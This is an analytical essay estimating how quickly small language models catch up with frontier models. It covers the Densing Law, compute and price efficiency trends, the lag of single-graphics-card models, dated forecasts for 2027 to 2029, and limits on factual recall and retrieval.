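A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3, about what MiniCPM-3-4B achieved in 2024. Llama-1, which Meta released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, so a reference model a tenth of its size would have scored at least as well.

The team then plotted density against release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density so far:

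ln(*ρ*ₘₐₓ) = *A* × *t* + *B*

Here *ρ*ₘₐₓ is the record density and *t* is the number of days since Llama-1. The slope *A* is estimated at 0.0073 a day, so the record density doubles every ln(2) / 0.0073 ≈ 95 days. The 2024 version covered 29 models. The November 2025 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 open models from February 2023 to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

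The tests are the most obvious weakness. They are few and widely known, and developers can tune their models to them or let similar questions into the training data. Newer models have had more opportunity for this than Llama-1 had, which probably makes the trend look steeper than it is. Xiao and colleagues tried to limit the problem by measuring only base models, which haven't gone through the final stages of training that turn them into assistants. They concede that many developers now mix material from those final stages into the first stage too.

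The line also runs only through the models that set density records. Developers release more models every year, so if each density estimate contains some error, the record will tend to rise even when nothing has improved, because the highest of 50 estimates tends to exceed the highest of 10. The record also doesn't show how dense a typical model is. Llama-3.1-405B was among the strongest open models of its time but not among the densest. Shrinking a model doesn't reliably make it denser either. Of the pruned and distilled models the team compared with their larger originals, only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density, perhaps because the others had too little training after they were cut down.

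Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, call the law "very suspect". They object that it measures models against a family of tiny in-house models, and they ask whether it simply reflects developers using ever more compute to train small models. The Tsinghua team's own explanation partly supports them. The team attributes the rise in density largely to more and better training data, and notes that Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. For a model of a given size, that increase requires nearly 11 times the training compute, so part of the rise in density came from extra computing.

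The rate has changed before. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, record density doubled about every 4.7 months before ChatGPT's release and every 3.1 months afterwards. Xiao and colleagues attribute the acceleration to heavier investment and more open models, and they expect the trend to last because they expect investment to continue. A collapse in AI spending might therefore slow the trend, which is a problem for anyone who uses the law to predict that collapse.

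Smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 suggest an even faster rate. On GPQA Diamond, an 8-billion-parameter model from May 2025 nearly matched a 32-billion-parameter one from January, so the size needed for roughly the same score halved twice in four months. But the law doesn't cover finished reasoning models like these, and the comparison uses only one science test.

Two studies from 2026, one on factual recall and one on training compute, include later models, though neither repeats the density calculation. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found no gain per parameter in recall of obscure facts among models released up to June 2026, so any continuing rise in density must come from other abilities.

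### Training compute: six times less a year, or sixty

To measure progress over several years, researchers need to compare models that never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this by giving each model a single capability number and each test a difficulty and a slope:

Score = *σ*(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated capabilities by fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary test with difficulty 2 and slope 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 88%.

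Ho and colleagues modelled capability as a constant *k* times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term for software quality, which includes data as well as algorithms. Better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. They concluded that the compute needed falls about sixfold each year.

The result depends heavily on *k*, the amount of capability gained from extra compute. The logarithm of the yearly saving is the yearly rise in the software term divided by *k*, so if the true *k* were half the estimate, the saving would be 36-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points out that the estimate of *k* comes from just 12 models in Meta's Llama families.

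MIRI's analysis does not use *k*. For each level on a combined index of ten tests, it takes the first model to reach that level and each later model that did so with less training compute than any before, then fits a line through them. A weighted average of the lines gives a 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level, and the median is 16-fold. The individual lines range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold.

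Such a wide range suggests that a few unusual models have a lot of influence. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, and a week of progress in the field can't plausibly explain the difference. However, leaving out Grok 3 doesn't make that line much less steep, and the median is less sensitive to such cases.

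Part of the dispute is over whether to count distilled models. Ho and colleagues left known ones out of their main estimate because a student model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. MIRI includes them because it wants to know how quickly others can catch up once a frontier model exists, and those others can use that model as a teacher. MIRI's choice is better for estimating when small models will reach today's frontier. But MIRI still measures training compute, and a 60-fold fall in training compute does not make a model 60 times smaller.

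The training compute needed for a given capability can fall faster than model size or the cost of use. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, but it had only about 2.4 times fewer total parameters. According to MIRI, it was also more expensive to use, because it wrote many more tokens at about the same cost per token.

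The two sides are closer than their headline figures suggest. MIRI's overall judgement is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho estimates 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. When Ho and colleagues tried a method like MIRI's, they got a median of about 10 and a range from 2 to 400, but they thought the method too unreliable to use for their main results.

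Other evidence points to much slower progress. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate a ceiling for each of six tests, meaning a score that few models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted the ceilings to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four tests, the share of newer models above the ceiling was within two percentage points of the expected share. The ceiling kept rising only in mathematics.

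That is hard to reconcile with a sixfold yearly saving across all subjects and models, which should have put many newer models above the old ceilings. The gains may be concentrated in mathematics and similar subjects where developers can check answers automatically, or a few unusually efficient models may be improving at that rate while most improve more slowly. Either would be a reason for caution about applying a single rate to all office work.

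### Why scale affects the gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones, as one would expect if algorithms improve steadily. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

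First they removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold, but the improvements together delivered only 7.9-fold. Generous allowances for better data and other changes they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

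Training models at a range of sizes revealed most of the missing gain. Before 2017, language models commonly used a design called an LSTM, and almost all now use the transformer. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage is about 350-fold. The Chinchilla rule, which gives a better balance between parameters and training text, contributes a further factor of 3.7. Total progress in this reconstruction is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two changes account for 88% of it, measured in logarithms.

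The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Its largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute budgets are about 100,000 times larger than its largest LSTM runs. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models. Ho thinks better data also explains much of the progress, partly because capabilities kept improving in 2025 with little growth in training compute.

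Small models gain less from this kind of progress, where "small" refers to the amount of training compute. The 8-billion-parameter model with 15 trillion training tokens fits on a laptop, yet its training took more than 50 times the compute that the study assumes for a notable model of 2023. It already has the full advantage of the transformer, unlike a model that a university group trains on a few processors.

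More seriously for laptop models, the big gains came from changes that developers can make only once. Mixture-of-experts models seem to become more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, because their training budgets keep growing, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer is a constant factor of two. The fast historical rate is therefore weak evidence that the next few years will bring the same. Any invention that works best at large scale will also help frontier models more than small ones, because frontier models have larger training budgets.

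*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another cause. Researchers may have invented methods that suit large scale because they expected budgets to keep growing. If so, more research on small models could produce methods that suit them, and companies now have a commercial reason to try.

### Price: what is left after hardware and competition

Xiao and colleagues note that a million tokens cost $20 with GPT-3.5 in December 2022 and 7.5 cents with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a better model, in August 2024, a 267-fold fall in 20 months. Over a longer period, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds only a 60-fold fall in the price of input tokens between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, or roughly a halving every year. The second comparison understates how much cheaper GPT-3's level of ability has become, because GPT-5.6 Luna is far more capable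 than GPT-3.

Token prices can also mislead, because newer models write more tokens. For *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the cost of running each model on a whole test, multiplying its token prices by the number of tokens it used. They took prices from April 2024 to October 2025, dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated that the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. That is far below earlier estimates of up to 1,000-fold, which used token prices and included the first months after ChatGPT's release.

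Some of that fall came from companies cutting their margins. To remove this effect, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which leave little room for a markup because any company may serve them. They then divided by the improvement in hardware, about 1.3-fold a year, which left a roughly threefold yearly fall that they attribute to better algorithms.

The threefold figure is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses it to calibrate an economic model, warns that it comes from two benchmarks and a "sliver of open models" over a short period. Margins on open models may also have fallen, in which case the part due to technical progress is smaller still. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, the study had only 19 models, too few to rule out the possibility that prices didn't fall.

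The yearly fall in price also varied widely with the level of capability. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest. An investor shouldn't apply the faster rate to routine work that cheap models have handled for years. The typical cost of running these tests, however, stayed level or rose, because newer and better models used more computing per question.

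If the cost of running a model depended only on its size, the Densing Law would imply that better models alone cut that cost 11-fold each year. The estimate from open-weight prices is a threefold yearly fall. The two figures cover different models and tests, so they need not match, and longer answers probably explain part of the difference. Still, companies that rent their models have not seen costs fall as fast as the density figures seem to imply.

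### How long until a small model matches a large one

The Densing Law gives a simple estimate of when a small model will match a given frontier model. If the large model has *F* parameters and the small one has *S*, the small one needs *F* / *S* times the density. When density doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t* / *T* in *t* months. Setting that equal to *F* / *S* gives:

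Months to match = *T* × log₂(*F* / *S*)

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, Li estimated 9.7 trillion parameters, and Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion after correcting his method, without trusting either number. These two sizes make a convenient range for a frontier model of late 2026. The time to match it, in months, would be:

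| Small model | Frontier model | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 1.5 trillion | 20 | 40 |
| 30 billion | 9.7 trillion | 29 | 58 |
| 8 billion | 1.5 trillion | 26 | 53 |
| 8 billion | 9.7 trillion | 36 | 72 |

With December 2026 as the starting point, a 30-billion-parameter model would match the smaller target in August 2028 at the published rate and in April 2030 at the slower rate. For the larger target, the dates are May 2029 and October 2031.

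The wait for the 30-billion-parameter model depends less on the frontier model's unknown size than on the doubling time. A target 6.5 times as large adds only nine months at the published rate, because each doubling in size adds one doubling time. If the doubling time is twice as long, the whole wait doubles. A larger target would cause the same delay at the published rate only if it had 75 trillion parameters instead of 1.5 trillion.

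The formula assumes that the frontier model is as dense as the densest model of its date. A very large model may well have only half that density, in which case a small model will match it one doubling time sooner. The formula also treats all abilities alike, which Li's result on obscure facts contradicts, and it does not predict how long the small model will take to write its answers.

The bigger assumption is that the trend continues. The law describes 26 months of releases, ending in April 2025, so even the earliest date in this calculation, August 2028, requires the trend to hold for another 40 months. The seven-month rate is illustrative rather than measured, but a slowdown is plausible because over-training is becoming more expensive and test scores are probably inflated.

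The rate can be checked well before 2028. The data ended twenty months ago. If density has kept doubling every 3.5 months, a base model with about 0.6 billion parameters should now match a record-setting 30-billion-parameter model from April 2025. If density has doubled every seven months instead, matching that model would take about 4 billion parameters.

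## How far small models trail the frontier

The Densing Law predicts how long a small model will take to match a large one. Researchers can also measure this lag once a small model has caught up. They pick a test and a score, then measure the time from when a frontier model first reached that score to when a model that fits on one consumer graphics card did.

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a single-card model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% in July 2025. No earlier frontier model on Epoch AI's list had reached 74%, so the lag at that score was just over seven months. But Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, a Microsoft model half the size of LG's, had scored 69% in April, less than five months after o1. The frontier had jumped from 62% to 75% in one release, so the lag for any small model that scored between those figures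 is counted from o1's release, and is shorter the earlier the small model came out.

### Epoch AI's study of single-card models

To smooth out such jumps, Epoch AI drew one trend line through the best frontier scores over time and another through the best single-card scores. It then measured the average time between the lines. The study came out in August 2025 and used four measures:

| Measure | What it reflects | Average lag |
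|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

The first three are not independent, because the index includes the other two tests.

Epoch AI set the size limit at 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 card, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, and at 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090, which has 32. It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 6.6 gigabytes to keep track of 8,000 tokens of text, and 2 gigabytes for other software. Reasoning models often write far more than 8,000 tokens. Keeping track of 20,000 tokens takes about 15 gigabytes, which would cut the RTX 5090's limit to roughly 25 billion parameters unless the model stores its text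 more compactly.

So part of the catching up came from bigger graphics cards. An RTX 5090 cost up to $2,500 at the time, and few office computers have a comparable card. Epoch AI also warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in real work may be somewhat longer. The 12-month lag in users' preferences is consistent with this, although it is an average over a period of rapid change. Google's Gemma 2 27B took a year to match the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on LM Arena, while Gemma 3 27B was less than five months behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

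The GPT-4 case also tests the time-to-match formula. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has never confirmed. At that size, the formula predicts that a 27-billion-parameter model would take 21 months to match it, nearly twice as long as it actually took. GPT-4 was probably much less dense than the best small models of its time. If the same is true of today's frontier models, the formula's dates of 2028 to 2031 for matching them are too late, at least when models are judged by which answers people prefer.

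### Single-card models in late 2026

Epoch AI's single-card data stop in August 2025, but newer scores allow a similar calculation. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, launched a Progress Index that puts old and new models on one scale. The index uses the same kind of statistics as Ho and colleagues' capability scores.

The small-model scores below are from early December, from Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, the German edition of its comparison of small open-weight models. The two larger models' scores come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

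| Model | Total parameters | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (the frontier) | Not published | 368 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 323 |
| Qwen4 35B A3B | 35 billion | 300 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 300 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 299 |
| MiniCPM5-15B | 15 billion | 264 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 256 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 253 |

Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, was the first proprietary model to reach 323. The best single-card models are still below that score, so they lag by at least six months. Between June and November the frontier rose by about nine points a month. If it rose at the same pace before June, it passed 300 in late March, which would make the lag eight or nine months.

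Other 2026 comparisons found similar gaps. On Epoch AI's combined scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B A3B scored 144.9 in February. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier, in April 2025. The small model's score is uncertain by several points either way, a range the frontier took most of 2025 to cross. In April 2026, according to HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*, Artificial Analysis found Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B comparable to GPT-5, then eight months old.

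On published scores, then, a good graphics card was six to ten months behind in 2026, much as it had been in 2025.

Those scores apply only if the user is willing to wait. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, from 20 November, lists Qwen3.8 27B at 303 when it reasons for as long as it can, 283 at its low setting and 262 with no reasoning. On a personal machine the user has to wait for the extra tokens, and turning reasoning off to get a quick reply leaves them with a model further behind the frontier. The scores also change as Artificial Analysis adds data. Nanbeige4.3-33B had 306 in November and 299 about two weeks later, so small differences in the table mean little.

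K2 Horizon 7B scored slightly above Gemma 4 31B, which is more than four times its size and came out in April. At that pace, the size needed for a given score halves about every three and a half months, the same as in the Densing Law, whose data ended nineteen months earlier. This is only one pair of models, though, and the pace looks faster than it was because Gemma 4 31B wasn't the best model of its size even in April.

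### Open-weight models of any size

Most published estimates of the lag cover open-weight models of any size, and they are shorter. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average at three months, or about 7 points on the ECI. In May 2026 it put it at four months, or 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Later estimates of the lag are mostly between three and seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks 324 open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, reports that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. At the rate closed models are improving, a lead of that size means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can.

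Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, tested models on coding, research and other work that agents do. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. More specialised tests show longer lags. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cyber security in October 2026, and a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

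Raschka's comparison is the most recent. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337 on the Progress Index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so measurements taken on different dates give different lags for the same model. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

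Raschka counts only publicly available models, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The public release date is the right one for judging where customers will take their work, because they can't buy an unreleased model.

This evidence tells us little about laptops, because the leading open-weight models are too large to run on one. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) compares the three leading open-weight models of April 2026, all of which have a trillion parameters or more. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to the blog of the software developer Simon Willison. At four bits per parameter, its weights alone need 1,400 gigabytes of memory, or more than 40 RTX 5090 cards. An enthusiast can run the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking at home, but doing so has taken two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

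On the Progress Index, the best open-weight model is 31 points below the frontier and the best single-card models are 68 points below. An investor who uses the four-month figure as the lag for office machines is probably underestimating that lag by at least a factor of two. The figure shows how soon a cloud company can rent out a near-equivalent of a frontier model.

### Public and private tests

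Public test questions can leak into training data, as may have happened with the Densing Law's tests, while the people who run a private test keep its questions secret.

A 2026 comparison covered nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each one, it measured the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open model doing the same, with thresholds usually five percentage points apart. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, the public benchmarks understate the gap by nearly half.

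Tuning to the tests is the obvious explanation, but faulty hosting may also contribute. People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's own service, so they often use another company that hosts the same model and promises not to keep the data. Some of these hosts run the model with small faults that lower its scores. Careful testers compare several hosts, but subtle faults are hard to find. Such faults would make open models look worse on private tests in particular.

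Hosting mistakes would have to be serious to account for the whole difference, since they would need to undo about four months of progress across several separately run tests. I expect they explain some of it. People who run a model on their own machine avoid the host's mistakes, though they can make their own.

All three of the comparison's reasoning benchmarks were private, so some of the gap on private tests may be due to reasoning rather than secrecy. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private mathematics tests, and closed models had some exposure to the questions in two others. Both advantages would exaggerate the gap.

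Artificial Analysis provides a second case. In October 2026 it rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of the weight fell on tests with private questions or answers. The best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. The new version also added different and harder work, including a coding test graded on whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's change. Secrecy therefore can't explain all of the wider gap here either, but the result is consistent with the first case.

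Single-card models do badly on the rebuilt index. Inkling 2 Mini, joint first among small models on the Progress Index, received a score of 20 from Artificial Analysis in November, while Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58 in October. That difference can't easily be converted into months behind the frontier, but it doesn't look small.

If public tests understate the single-card lag by the same proportion, the estimate of six to ten months becomes about 11 to 18 months. That correction is probably too large, because the combined indexes already include some private tests. On the other hand, Epoch AI suspects that developers tune small models more than large ones. A lag of about a year seems a fair central guess, in which case a model running on a single card would match today's frontier around the end of 2027. The wait could be longer, because every measured lag is for a level that small models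 have already reached, so the data leave out the levels that are hardest for them to reach.

### Forecasts with dates

In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk at an engineering conference in mid-2026, Osman (2026) predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 within about 18 months, or by late 2027. He called this prediction conservative. He runs a company that helps people and businesses run their own models, so he has a commercial interest in being right.

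His main assumption is that the Densing Law continues. Going from GLM-5.2's roughly 750 billion parameters to the 40 billion that fit on the card takes a little over four halvings, or 15 months at the law's published pace and 30 months at half that pace. To meet his date, density has to double at least every 4.3 months, unless GLM-5.2 was less dense than the best models of its time.

Osman's best example is Qwen 3.6 27B, which he says beat the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 within two or three months. It beat the larger model on some coding tests but trailed it on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. He also says his earlier prediction, that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on one workstation card, came true in three months. He didn't name a test for that prediction or for the new forecast.

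The deadline is generous compared with past lags. GLM-5.2 roughly matches GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026, so Osman is allowing about 21 months for models that run on a consumer card to reach that level. If the frontier did pass 300 on the Progress Index in March, single-card models may already be close to his target, a year early. The forecast fails if, at the end of 2027, no model that runs at useful speed in 32 gigabytes equals GLM-5.2 on tests whose questions its developers haven't seen. That would also be strong evidence that the published lags of six to ten months measured something narrower than general capability.

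In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder expects a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 to run in 16 gigabytes of memory by early 2029. He assumes that open-weight models will keep following the frontier at a distance, as they have so far. He also finds Fable 5 little better than its predecessors for his everyday questions about cooking, fitness and cars, which suggests that many people could settle for the capability of an older model.

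Sixteen gigabytes is a much tighter limit than Osman's. By Epoch AI's memory calculations, it fits a model of about 12 billion parameters, or fewer on a laptop where other programs share the memory. K2 Horizon 7B fits, and it scores 256 on the Progress Index, 67 points below Fable 5's level. Closing that gap by March 2029 would take a gain of about 2.4 points a month. That pace looks modest if models of this size improve roughly as fast as single-card models, the best of which are now 47 points above Gemma 4 31B, released eight months ago.

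The forecast is most likely to fail on knowledge. Fable 5 led on a test of factual recall when Artificial Analysis tested it in June 2026, and accuracy on that test rises strongly with size among open-weight models. A 12-billion-parameter model might match Fable 5 at coding and still answer far fewer factual questions correctly. Pateder's forecast is wrong if no model running entirely within 16 gigabytes matches Fable 5 across a broad set of private tests by the end of March 2029, and half wrong if one matches it on everything except facts. The forecast can be checked earlier, because on a steady path the best model that fits in 16 gigabytes should score about 287 on the Progress Index by the end of 2027.

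## What small models still lack

Combined scores such as the Progress Index average many tests, so a small model can match a large one's score and still be much worse at some kinds of work. Small models recall fewer facts than large ones and are less reliable on long jobs that involve tools. They are becoming more reliable on these jobs as training methods improve, but factual recall has so far not improved at all for models of a given size.

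### Why size limits stored facts

A short procedure can cover endless cases, so a model that has learned to add can add numbers it never saw in training. Unrelated facts can't be worked out this way. A model can give the year a museum opened only if it has stored that year, because the museum's name doesn't reveal it.

Bits measure the information needed to store a fact, and each bit settles one choice between two equally likely options. Storing a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512, roughly the number of years in that range. Experiments that Bojie Li cites in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* suggest that language models store between 2 and 3.6 bits of factual information per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store at most 16 billion bits, enough for about 1.8 billion founding years and nothing else.

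Names and titles take more bits to store than years, and a model's parameters also have to hold grammar and reasoning. A fact usually has to appear many times in training before a model learns it. Li cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, the free database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. If capacity grows in proportion to size, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold less than 1% of Wikidata.

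The same arithmetic limits quantisation. A parameter stored in one bit can hold at most one bit of information, so a one-bit model with 27 billion parameters can hold at most 27 billion bits, half of what it could hold at 2 bits per parameter. A model that was already near the higher limit would have to lose facts when reduced to one bit. One-bit models do fairly well on programming tests, but those tests might not reveal the loss.

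### What a test of obscure facts found

Li's test, first published in April 2026, has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many are about when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li sorted them using a series of six models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question's tier depends on the first model in the series to answer it, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none could answer.

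In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, scores across 89 open-weight models rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of total parameters, and size accounted for about 92% of the variation (R² = 0.917). In the revised version, which covers 93 models, each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, so a model with 30 billion parameters would score about 27 points below one with 1.5 trillion. The gain is greatest for moderately obscure facts (the fourth tier), at 30 points per tenfold increase. It is only 7 points for well-known facts (the first tier), so someone who asks mainly about these may hardly notice the difference.

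For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted scores better than active ones did, so this design doesn't let a laptop hold more facts.

Li then checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. If the Densing Law applied to facts, scores at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 points a year. Across 96 models with known release dates, they didn't rise at all. The revised paper uses 100 models released up to June 2026 and finds a gain of 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. By contrast, scores at a fixed size on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month.

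### What survived the re-analysis

Li also used the line in reverse to estimate the size of closed models from their scores, which is the least reliable part of the work. The two critics who called the Densing Law "very suspect" re-ran the analysis and flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. For example, a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two researchers.

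They also found a problem with the scoring. Li's method took marks off for wrong answers, so a model could score below zero on a tier. The paper stated that such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This raised small models' scores most, because they guess wrongly more often. The line became flatter as a result, so a high score implied a much larger model. With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

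Li has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 questions, and now estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Largely the same questions have now produced three very different estimates, which is a good reason not to rely on any of them. The method also underestimates models that decline to answer when unsure. It puts Claude Opus 4.8 at just 236 billion parameters.

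The finding about time held up much better. The critics repeated the calculation allowing for differences between developers and model families, and again without the open models that Li had used to sort the questions. The trend stayed close to zero in each case. Li presents this as a falsification of the Densing Law, but the critics conclude only that recall of rare facts hasn't improved at a fixed model size. The law was never meant to cover that kind of recall, and performance on reasoning and coding tests did improve.

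Even the narrower reading weakens the first step of the investment argument. If the pattern continues, a model with 30 billion parameters in 2028 will recall about as many obscure facts as a model of that size does today. A developer can choose which facts to include, so a small model for tax accountants could know a lot about tax but would have less room for everything else.

### Looking facts up

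Small models can search the web for facts they lack, and they need to. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) reports that, without search, Gemma-3-12B correctly answered only 5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, and Qwen3-32B only 3%. Qwen declined to answer 68% of the questions, which at least lets users know that it lacks an answer. Gemma declined only 16% and answered most of the rest incorrectly.

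Small models also tend to gain the most from outside text. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) compared models with and without a searchable store of documents and estimated larger gains for smaller models on seven of nine tests. Enlarging the store soon brought little further improvement.

Older small models were bad at using what a search returns. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave models from 2024 passages that contained the answers to the test questions. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it couldn't answer alone, or about 21% with more lenient marking. With the passages, it also got wrong 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without them. Llama-3.1-8B's score on 200 questions fell from 24% to 17.5% when it was given passages from an ordinary search, which usually failed to find the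 answer.

Small models also tend to search too little. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, compared Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The smaller one made 1.7 searches per question, and a version trained on the larger one's successful searches still made only 1.9, against 3.0 for the larger model. The larger model sometimes answered from memory, and the small one had copied the habit without having the memory. Finding the right text was its main difficulty. Given the passages that had led the larger model to correct answers, the small model answered 75% of the same questions correctly. When the researchers trained it only on examples that looked everything up, it nearly caught up on some tests:

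| Test | 1.7 billion, original | 1.7 billion, trained to always search | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 42.3 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Bamboogle (combining facts) | 50.6 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (long, difficult searches) | 3.2 | 10.0 | 21.0 |

A model that always searches takes longer to reply. Suppose, for illustration, that each search takes one second and returns 3,000 tokens, and that a laptop reads 300 tokens a second. Three searches would then add 33 seconds to a reply. A small model can't safely save time by skipping the searches it seems not to need. When Liu and colleagues had the small model answer from memory on the 10% of searches where it was most confident, its score fell by about 15 points, compared with 0.6 for the larger model.

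A web search also sends part of the request off the device, which weakens the privacy case for running a model locally. Storing documents on the device avoids this, but the collection has to be large. Pandey used half a million passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia, and found answers to none of 500 questions about obscure subjects.

Search results can be wrong, and a model that knows less is less able to notice. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote real search results to support a plausible wrong answer. Gemma 4 12B repeated the wrong answer 79% of the time and Gemma 4 31B 66%. Four leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so about half the time. When Gemma 4 12B had answered a question correctly without searching, the false results still changed its answer 70% of the time, compared with 33% to 40% for the commercial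 models.

How much this matters depends on how often searches return such falsehoods. If they did so for one question in twenty, the 12-billion-parameter model would be misled on about 4% of all questions and a leading model on about 2.5%. Those error rates are tolerable for trivia, but less so for checking the dose of a medicine. Telling models to verify what they found reduced the problem.

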